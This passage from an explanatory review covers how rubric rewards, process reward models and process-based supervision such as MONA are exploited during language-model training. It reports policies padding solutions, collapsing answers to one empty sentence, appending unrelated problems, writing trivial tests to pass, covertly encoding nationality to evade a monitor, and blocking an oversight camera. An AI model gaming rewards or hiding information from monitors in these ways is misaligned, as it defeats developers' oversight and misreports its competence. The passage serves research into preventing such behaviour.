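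*Eat Your Precision* (2026) suggests a different repair. A coverage reward measures recall, the share of the requested content that appears in the answer. The proposed reward combines it with precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct, through a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, this is

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

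Suppose only two of the eight reminders in the invented example are necessary. The answer that lists all eight has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.38. The answer with the decision and the two necessary reminders has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57.

### Where rubric training helped

Medicine was the worst case. To compare domains, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored answers on four general criteria, including whether they addressed the main request first and avoided unhelpful material. The table shows how those scores changed from the untrained model, and how much credit the reward gave for naming an item without analysing it.

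| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Change after weighted-sum training | Change after ProRubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +1.3 | +16.0 | +24.3 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Science | −0.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Medicine | +7.3 | −28.9 | −15.6 |

Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy, almost unanimously in writing and by a smaller margin in dialogue. The researchers do not know why writing improved. In science, answers received no credit for naming an item but still received credit for correct, unrequested material, and they became more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs with a clear winner.

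Users sometimes need a complete answer. On ResearchQA, a test that asks for surveys of research topics, ordinary rubric training raised the score from 51.8 to 62.9. ProRubric scored slightly lower, at 61.1, because it tended to summarise the main methods and leave out niche ones.

### Rubrics that change during training

A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random part of each rubric at each training step, a method they call rubric dropout. All answers to a question face the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable:

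$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where m is 1 for the criteria that stay and 0 for those removed.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, which removes some of the grading criteria during training, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined when Claude graded it, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropout raised the scores Claude gave late in training by up to 3 points on hard HealthBench questions and 7 points on ResearchQA. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none.

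Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with dropout removing half the criteria. The peaks were similar, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. Almost all of these results come from single runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that moment without a panel of stronger judges. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Because the gap measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, it can show when training with a weak judge is no longer useful, but not whether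 the rubric itself is bad.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But dropout does little to discourage answers that offer reminders in place of the right decision. No matter which four of the nine criteria in the invented rubric were removed, the answer with the right decision would not score higher.

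Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes the rubric in response to the policy's mistakes. The judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and supports it with evidence, and the answer gets the lowest of the three scores as credit. Between stages of training, the method rewrites ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often fails. On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with GRPO and an unchanging judge. Gains on three open-ended tests were 1.3 to 3.8 points. The PubMedQA result is useful because it does not depend on a judge's opinion, but on that test other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric.

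The finished rubric was much less useful on its own. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on it from the start, the policy got only 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on hard HealthBench questions and 20.7% on a dental imaging test, scoring below ordinary GRPO on both. They suggest that criteria written for a policy's late mistakes guide it poorly early in training, though they ran each configuration only once.

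A rubric can also be tested before any training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that earns full marks and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. One such answer named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and it passed because the original rubric checked only the name. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. The paper calls this only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

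The attack succeeds only if the bad answer earns full marks, so it is good for finding missing or vague criteria. It would not flag the answer with eight reminders and no decision, which scores 0.8.

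## What step-by-step rewards teach

A rubric rewards an answer for what it contains, so an answer can score well without sound reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, which should expose an invalid step in an otherwise convincing solution. After step i, it gives the score

$$r_i = R(x,\; s_1, \ldots, s_i)$$

where x is the problem and s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far. To build a PRM, developers collect solutions in which every step has a label, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad, and train a language model to predict the labels. Some PRMs output only a number. Generative PRMs write out a verdict on each step, sometimes after an explanation. In either case, the meaning of the score depends on what the labels measured.

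### Where the step labels come from

People can supply the labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a problem and a reference solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake in a model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Steps before the mistake were labelled "correct", and the mistake and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". These labels record the annotator's judgment of whether the reasoning so far is valid. They are expensive. The largest early collection, PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, has 800,000 labels but covers only about 12,000 problems, according to Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) in *ScalePRM*.

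A cheaper method, which a system called Math-Shepherd introduced, needs only the correct final answer. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label reflects how often it succeeds:

$$\text{value of a step} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{\text{continuations tried}}$$

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this value from correctness, because a valid step is not always more likely to lead to the right answer. Suppose one step contains an arithmetic error that the model corrects in six of eight continuations, so its value is 0.75. Another step is valid but starts a difficult argument that the model completes in only two of eight, so its value is 0.25. A PRM trained on these labels would score the invalid step higher. That ranking may be sensible for choosing which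 partial solution to continue, but it is weak evidence of whether a step is valid. The value also depends on which model writes the continuations, since a stronger model corrects more errors and so gives invalid steps higher values.

A stronger model can also judge the steps directly. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but not errors that the checking model makes every time.

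PRMs also located errors better when the checking model that labeled their training data was told the correct final answer than when it checked once without it, but PRMs trained on labels from the vote did slightly better still. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of a model that knows the answer to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong.

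*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a PRM that reads ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The labels therefore come from a mechanical check rather than an opinion or a success rate.

### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding steps with rewarding final answers on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and had people check solutions with correct final answers for invalid steps.

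| How the policy learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions with correct answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
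| From human solutions | PRM trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Policies trained in the two ways gave wrong answers at similar rates, but those that learned only from final answers wrote more invalid steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but it gave "there are 2 days in a day" as its reason for doubling the daily six.

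The rates of invalid steps are rough. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and rise to 22.8% if one annotator's mark were enough.

The reward model trained on final answers did almost as well as the PRM, which Uesato and colleagues had not expected. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where an invalid step rarely leads to the right answer.

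In 2023, Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems and found a clearer advantage for step labels. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test. Rahman and colleagues point out that most of this early work used process reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy.

### From step scores to a single reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number per solution, so developers must combine the step scores. In an invented example, a solution's four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, and the third contains an error. The policy could correct the error, add six trivial steps at the end that each score 1.0, or replace the whole solution with one empty sentence that scores 0.98 because it contains no mistake.

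| Rule for combining scores | Original solution | With six trivial steps | One empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Averaging the step scores rewards padding, because trivial steps raise the average without fixing the error. Padding with perfectly scored steps doesn't change the minimum or the product, but both measures favour solutions with few substantive steps, since each one could lower the score.

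How well the last score summarizes the solution depends on what it measures. If it measures only the last step, it doesn't reflect the error in the third. If it measures the whole solution so far, a rise from 0.2 to 0.95 should mean that the last step repaired the error. A PRM trained on human labels like those of Uesato and colleagues should never show such a rise, because those labels mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect.

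That labelling rule suits current models poorly, because they often notice and correct their own mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore built a PRM that estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks valid reasoning (α) and that it repairs invalid reasoning (β). The probability p that the reasoning is valid then changes at each step according to

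$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose an error has lowered p to 0.2, and the next step has a 5% chance of breaking valid reasoning. If that step builds on the error, with a repair probability β of 0.05, p becomes 0.23. If the step finds and fixes the error, with β = 0.9, p rises to 0.91. An ordinary good-looking step therefore can't restore the score by itself, provided the PRM can distinguish a repair from a continuation. When Gan and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in a search that used the PRM to pick the most promising partial solutions.

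### How well PRMs locate errors

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first invalid step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, with errors marked by human experts. The score is 100 times the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A PRM that accepted everything would score zero, because it would get every sound solution right but every flawed one wrong.

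| Model | Source of step labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Success of continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K, 7B | People | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | None | 61.9 |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM, 4B | People, plus final answers | 65.8 |
| Rahman and colleagues' PRM, 14B | Votes by a stronger model | 67.5 |

The table shows progress, but even the highest score leaves many errors. If Rahman and colleagues' PRM were equally accurate on flawed and sound solutions, it would misjudge about a third of each. The table cannot show which labels are best, because the underlying models differ in size and age.

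A PRM's performance also depends on how difficult the problems are. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 70.8 on grade-school problems but only 21.0 on the hardest olympiad set. A developer who tested it only on easy problems would have badly overestimated its performance on hard ones.

A PRM can be good at picking correct answers without being good at locating errors. When Gan and colleagues trained their PRM only on final answers, it chose a correct solution from a set of candidates 74.2% of the time, almost as often as the full version (74.4%). But it scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.8 for the full version. A version trained only on the human step labels scored 58.3 on ProcessBench and chose a correct solution 72.0% of the time, but it had less training data, so the kind of label may not be what caused the differences.

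### Changes of style and changes of logic

If a PRM judges reasoning, its score should stay about the same when only the wording changes and fall when the logic changes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* on two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and one from Skywork. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench or the questions attached to them. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

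| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

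Both PRMs passed the style test, but the results on logic were uneven. The Qwen PRM nearly always detected that the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but it often missed that the whole question was different. In one such case, the question was about the length of a red rope, and the solution was about the miles Jeff walks to work.

The results for unrelated questions conflict. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, with most scores dropping by about 0.8, while Qwen largely missed it. But by their averages, Qwen's scores dropped more, so it is unclear which PRM handled this change better.

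Some of the small drops in score may be reasonable. In the researchers' example of an unfounded assumption, a step assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. If nothing later depends on the assumption, the conclusion still follows. Solutions that already contained an error may also have started with scores too low to fall much.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning, but this is too strong for the Qwen PRM, which ignored changes of wording and heavily penalised two of the four changes of logic. The results better fit a narrower claim they cite from Xu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that PRMs often rely on shallow cues of consistency instead of the causal structure of the reasoning. A solution about Jeff's walk is consistent from one line to the next whatever the question was, so a PRM that checks mainly for consistency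 would accept it. The small drops in score when the question was removed also support this, although a solution often repeats enough of the question for a reader to reconstruct it.

Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimisation program to search for text strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The program succeeded easily against a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, had only a slight effect on the larger Skywork PRM, and failed against the Qwen PRM. However, the Qwen PRM's resistance to this kind of attack did not protect it in training.

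### Training on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the small Skywork PRM's score for the last step, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

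To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had it solve problems from AIME 2025, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Rephrasing should not change the reward if the reward reflects better reasoning.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The figure applies only to the Skywork run, although their abstract presents it more generally. They also report no rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so some of the drop could come from rephrasing itself. In the earlier test, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, which makes a large effect less likely, but that test used the larger Skywork PRM.

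The other 57% survived rephrasing, so it depends on what the solutions contain. But it is not evidence of better reasoning either, because almost all the answers were still wrong. The policy had learned to write elaborate mathematics that the PRM scored highly.

In the other run, the reward was the Qwen PRM's lowest step score. It reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Answer-checking judges accept similar openers even though they contain no answer. This PRM made a different mistake, or arguably none, because it was meant to find the first wrong step and the sentence has none. The fault was in using the absence of errors as the whole reward, as in the last column of the invented example.

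These runs exaggerate the danger for a well-designed system. The policy was so weak that it could almost never earn the reward by solving a problem, so it could raise its score only by making its responses look better. The experiment used few problems, and both PRMs were small open models. Giving no reward to responses without an answer would have prevented the collapse into one sentence. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit such weaknesses through ordinary training, without anyone looking for them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the outcome, and running a trial like this one before putting a PRM into use.

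### Padding and merging steps

Some exploits come from the formula that combines the scores. Rahman and colleagues trained a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several formulas. One was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the PRM marks as correct, and y is 1 if the PRM's final verdict on the solution is yes and 0 if it is no. In the invented solution, three of four steps are correct and the verdict is no, so the reward is 0.30. With six trivial steps added, nine of ten are correct and the reward is 0.36.

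The policy learned to pad its solutions. One problem asked for every number base above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training steps, the policy's solution took 19 steps, and after 270 training steps it took 39. The longer solution begins with a step that only states the need to understand the problem, and it uses three steps instead of one to rewrite 17 as b + 7.

Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but the longer one lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two steps later. If the PRM marked this step wrong, the 39-step solution would lose about 0.010 of its reward, compared with about 0.021 for one wrong step in a 19-step solution. Padding therefore reduces the penalty for each error as well as making solutions look more thorough.

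A different formula had the opposite effect. It divided each step's reward by the total number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. The policy began putting its whole solution into a single step, which Rahman and colleagues call step reduction. The PRM usually marked the first part of that step as correct, which was enough to earn the full step reward. Neither behaviour changes the mathematics, and which one appears depends on how the formula counts steps.

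The policy could also earn a high reward from the PRM by solving a problem it hadn't been assigned. It would attempt the assigned problem, then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about a woman's morning walk, where the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix by −½ and received a perfect reward of 1.0. With this exploit, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers fixed it by rejecting any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

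### Where step rewards improved accuracy

PRMs have a better record in choosing solutions than in training policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that in selection or search, PRMs with reliable step scores often beat reward models that score only the whole answer, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. A policy in training can learn to write whatever the PRM overrates, whereas selection only picks from what an unchanged policy already writes.

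Even using a PRM to select answers can lower accuracy. Across six models, a single answer to a MATH problem was right 64.4% of the time, and choosing from 8 to 128 candidates with Gan and colleagues' PRM raised this to 74.4%. But when they used a PRM trained only on part of PRM800K to choose among one DeepSeek model's answers, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0%, worse than picking an answer at random. The PRM may have handled these answers badly because the DeepSeek model writes long solutions and revises them as it goes, while PRM800K has no labels after the first error.

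In training, Rahman and colleagues got the best overall results when the reward came from the PRM's final verdict, which it gave after explaining its judgment of each step. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| PRM's verdict, without explanations | 44.1% |
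| PRM's verdict, with explanations | 47.4% |

The improvement over the known answers was about as large when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem, so it does not depend on one lucky set of answers. In a separate check on three of the test sets, rewards assigned by coin flip produced no improvement. One possible reason for the PRM's advantage is that it can reject a correct answer with flawed steps. On ProcessBench, though, which measures how well a model locates errors, the PRM that wrote explanations scored slightly lower than the one that did not (65.7 against 67.5), so a higher score there did not mean a better reward.

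Using step verdicts along with the final verdict could improve results. In one method, the policy learned only from steps marked correct in its better solutions and steps marked incorrect in its worse ones. This method scored 44.0% on three of the test sets, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the policy also padded its solutions. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions, so it no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones.

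*VeriGate* (2026) describes PRM scores as too easily exploited to be the main reward. It uses them only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, a case in which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the problem. Gan and colleagues adopted this method and compared several PRMs.

| Training | Average accuracy on six test sets | AIME | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 23.3% | 66.3% |
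| Final answers only | 63.0% | 23.3% | 70.9% |
| Plus a PRM trained on some of PRM800K | 59.0% | 16.7% | 67.4% |
| Plus Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3% | 31.1% | 69.7% |
| Plus Gan and colleagues' PRM | 65.4% | 38.9% | 70.7% |

A poor PRM cancelled the benefit of training, even though it affected only problems on which every answer had failed. Gan and colleagues' PRM raised the average by 2.4 points, but the whole gain came from AIME, one of six test sets, so the headline result depends on one small competition. This pattern fits the method, since a policy is most likely to fail every attempt on the hardest problems.

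Step rewards can improve answers while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school word problems. A program, rather than a PRM, calculated the step reward. It compared the calculations in each solution with those in a reference solution, rewarded the share that matched, and penalized solutions that were much too long.

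| Reward | Correct answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not reported |

According to the abstract, the policy rewarded only for steps wrote more valid reasoning than the one rewarded for final answers, but these figures show the reverse. The step-rewarded policy wrote 10 valid solutions out of 45, against 18 for the other. That gap could be chance, and each accuracy comes from a single training run. The step-rewarded policy's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, and GPT-4o often marked them as self-contradictory. The reward checked whether the expected numbers appeared, so a solution could earn credit for each number without a valid argument connecting them.

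## What checking only the result misses

Rubrics and step scores can both reward work that only looks right, so a developer might prefer to check results and ignore how a model reached them. This works fairly well for a maths problem with a known answer, but less well when nobody will know the result for years or when the model can influence how people measure it.

### The argument for supervising process

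*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues for process-based systems over outcome-based ones, in which developers adjust everything to improve a final score. In a process-based system, developers divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space.

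One reason to prefer checking the process is that some results, such as the effects of a policy over decades, come too late or cost too much to use for training. A reviewer can still check the work behind a forecast. If the forecast is about whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for example, the reviewer can check whether each cited study was a randomised trial of similar people.

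The other reason is that reward hacking could become catastrophic. If the easiest way to raise the measured reward is to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions, a capable enough system will eventually do that. Stuhlmüller and Byun think developers may be able to avoid this if they understand what each component does and why it does it well.

They conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always do better on any one metric, and that this approach won in computer vision and language processing. They hoped a process-based system would protect itself by rejecting any change that left a component without a clear role. A commenter asked why anyone would build in such a rule under strong pressure to optimise for results. Reinforcement learning on checkable final answers has since become a prominent way to train reasoning models, which fits the commenter's doubt. The argument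 also depends on a supervisor who can tell a valid step from a merely plausible one, and many of the judges described so far could not.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In MONA, an action earns only its own reward and the overseer's approval:

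$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, and γ discounts later rewards. In the second formula, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

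In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An LLM judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests, which is 1.0 either way, so it doesn't favour easy tests.

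The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way appeared to comply because it stopped mentioning nationality, but it still used it. It described a Welsh applicant's tiny surplus of income over expenses favourably,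 but wrote that the same surplus needed careful consideration for an otherwise identical English applicant. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced this model's performance but did not affect the MONA model.

This doesn't show that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality covertly. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

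The approval must not depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten application, and the model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text. This rules out the step labels many PRMs use, which are based on how often continuations succeed.

Good approval is also hard to provide. In a simple grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that plan far enough ahead block the camera with one box and then push in both. *MONA*, which relies on an overseer's approval, prevents this if the overseer's estimates are good. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced a perfect overseer with one that had learned to give approval. The best version produced no observed hacking, but the agent did what the researchers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9%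 under the perfect overseer.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, because an agent cannot learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't see that the plan is good. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. For that reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm.

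Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Each step an overseer sees is the outcome of a hidden process. An AI could think for five hours and then propose to send an email, and the overseer would judge only the email. Training would favour proposals that look better to the overseer than they are, and the AI's explanations could become subtly manipulative. Byrnes still accepts that process-based supervision solves a narrower problem, because training would no longer reinforce harmful real-world actions that happen to succeed unnoticed.

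Byrnes mainly objects that very capable systems trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He bases this on an expectation that such systems will learn somewhat as human brains do, and says the objection might not apply to language models. The concern about persuasive proposals does not depend on that expectation. In their own analysis, Farquhar and colleagues also find that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval.

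### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Checking results also rewards lucky mistakes. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the expected reward for correct answers as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the chance that the reasoning is valid and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.68, and about 12% of the rewarded answers rest on invalid reasoning. Training reinforces those answers as strongly as the rest.

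Claude judged that 26.28% of the correct answers in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. In one example, the problem is to find the fewest weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model's solution begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. The heavier pair would normally sink whether or not it contained the counterfeit, so the deductions that follow are invalid, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

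*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relied more on human judges. After an automated first pass, four annotators examined solutions with correct final answers from a small Qwen3 model trained only on outcomes. They sorted 131 flaws into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In another 22 cases, a bad method happened to give the right number, as in canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

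In each of the 21 "Miracle Steps", the model jumped to a correct expression that its earlier steps didn't justify. In one solution, it tried two pairs of functions that failed, then suddenly produced the right pair. It checked that pair only for n = 1, then declared it the unique solution.

To find out where such answers came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers. But a list of 64 may include the right answer even if the model hadn't memorised it, and if the comparison rests on the 21 classified cases, the difference is only weak evidence.

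Stronger models made such errors too. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because the small model had used flawed reasoning in all its correct answers to them. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The rates could be much lower on ordinary questions.

### Shortcuts on science problems

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits, in 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 decided by majority vote whether a solution had replaced the essential step with a shortcut. The table shows some of the results.

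| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini overtook it once flagged answers no longer counted. Gemini's low rate of flagged answers may partly reflect the panel's rules. No model judged its own solutions, so Gemini's were flagged only when both of the other judges agreed.

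The panel agreed with experts with PhDs in the relevant field on 75.4% of a sample of solutions. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts had labelled as shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of those they had cleared. Ren and colleagues therefore call their shortcut rates lower bounds, but with these error rates the panel would overstate the true rate whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut. Most of the models' rates are below that.

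A shortcut in this study can also be a valid step. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it was. The model took the sixth root, searched for primes nearby, and multiplied sequences of them until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The solution is therefore weak evidence that the model knows that theory, but the match still proves the answer is right, because a number has only one prime factorisation.

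Telling models not to use shortcuts and letting them decline to answer partly separated the two kinds of success. For the three models on the panel, the strictest instructions lowered the rate of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Without flagged answers, accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost score came from flagged answers. However, the instructions also made models give up on some problems they could have solved properly.

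### Filtering with process scores or rewarding them

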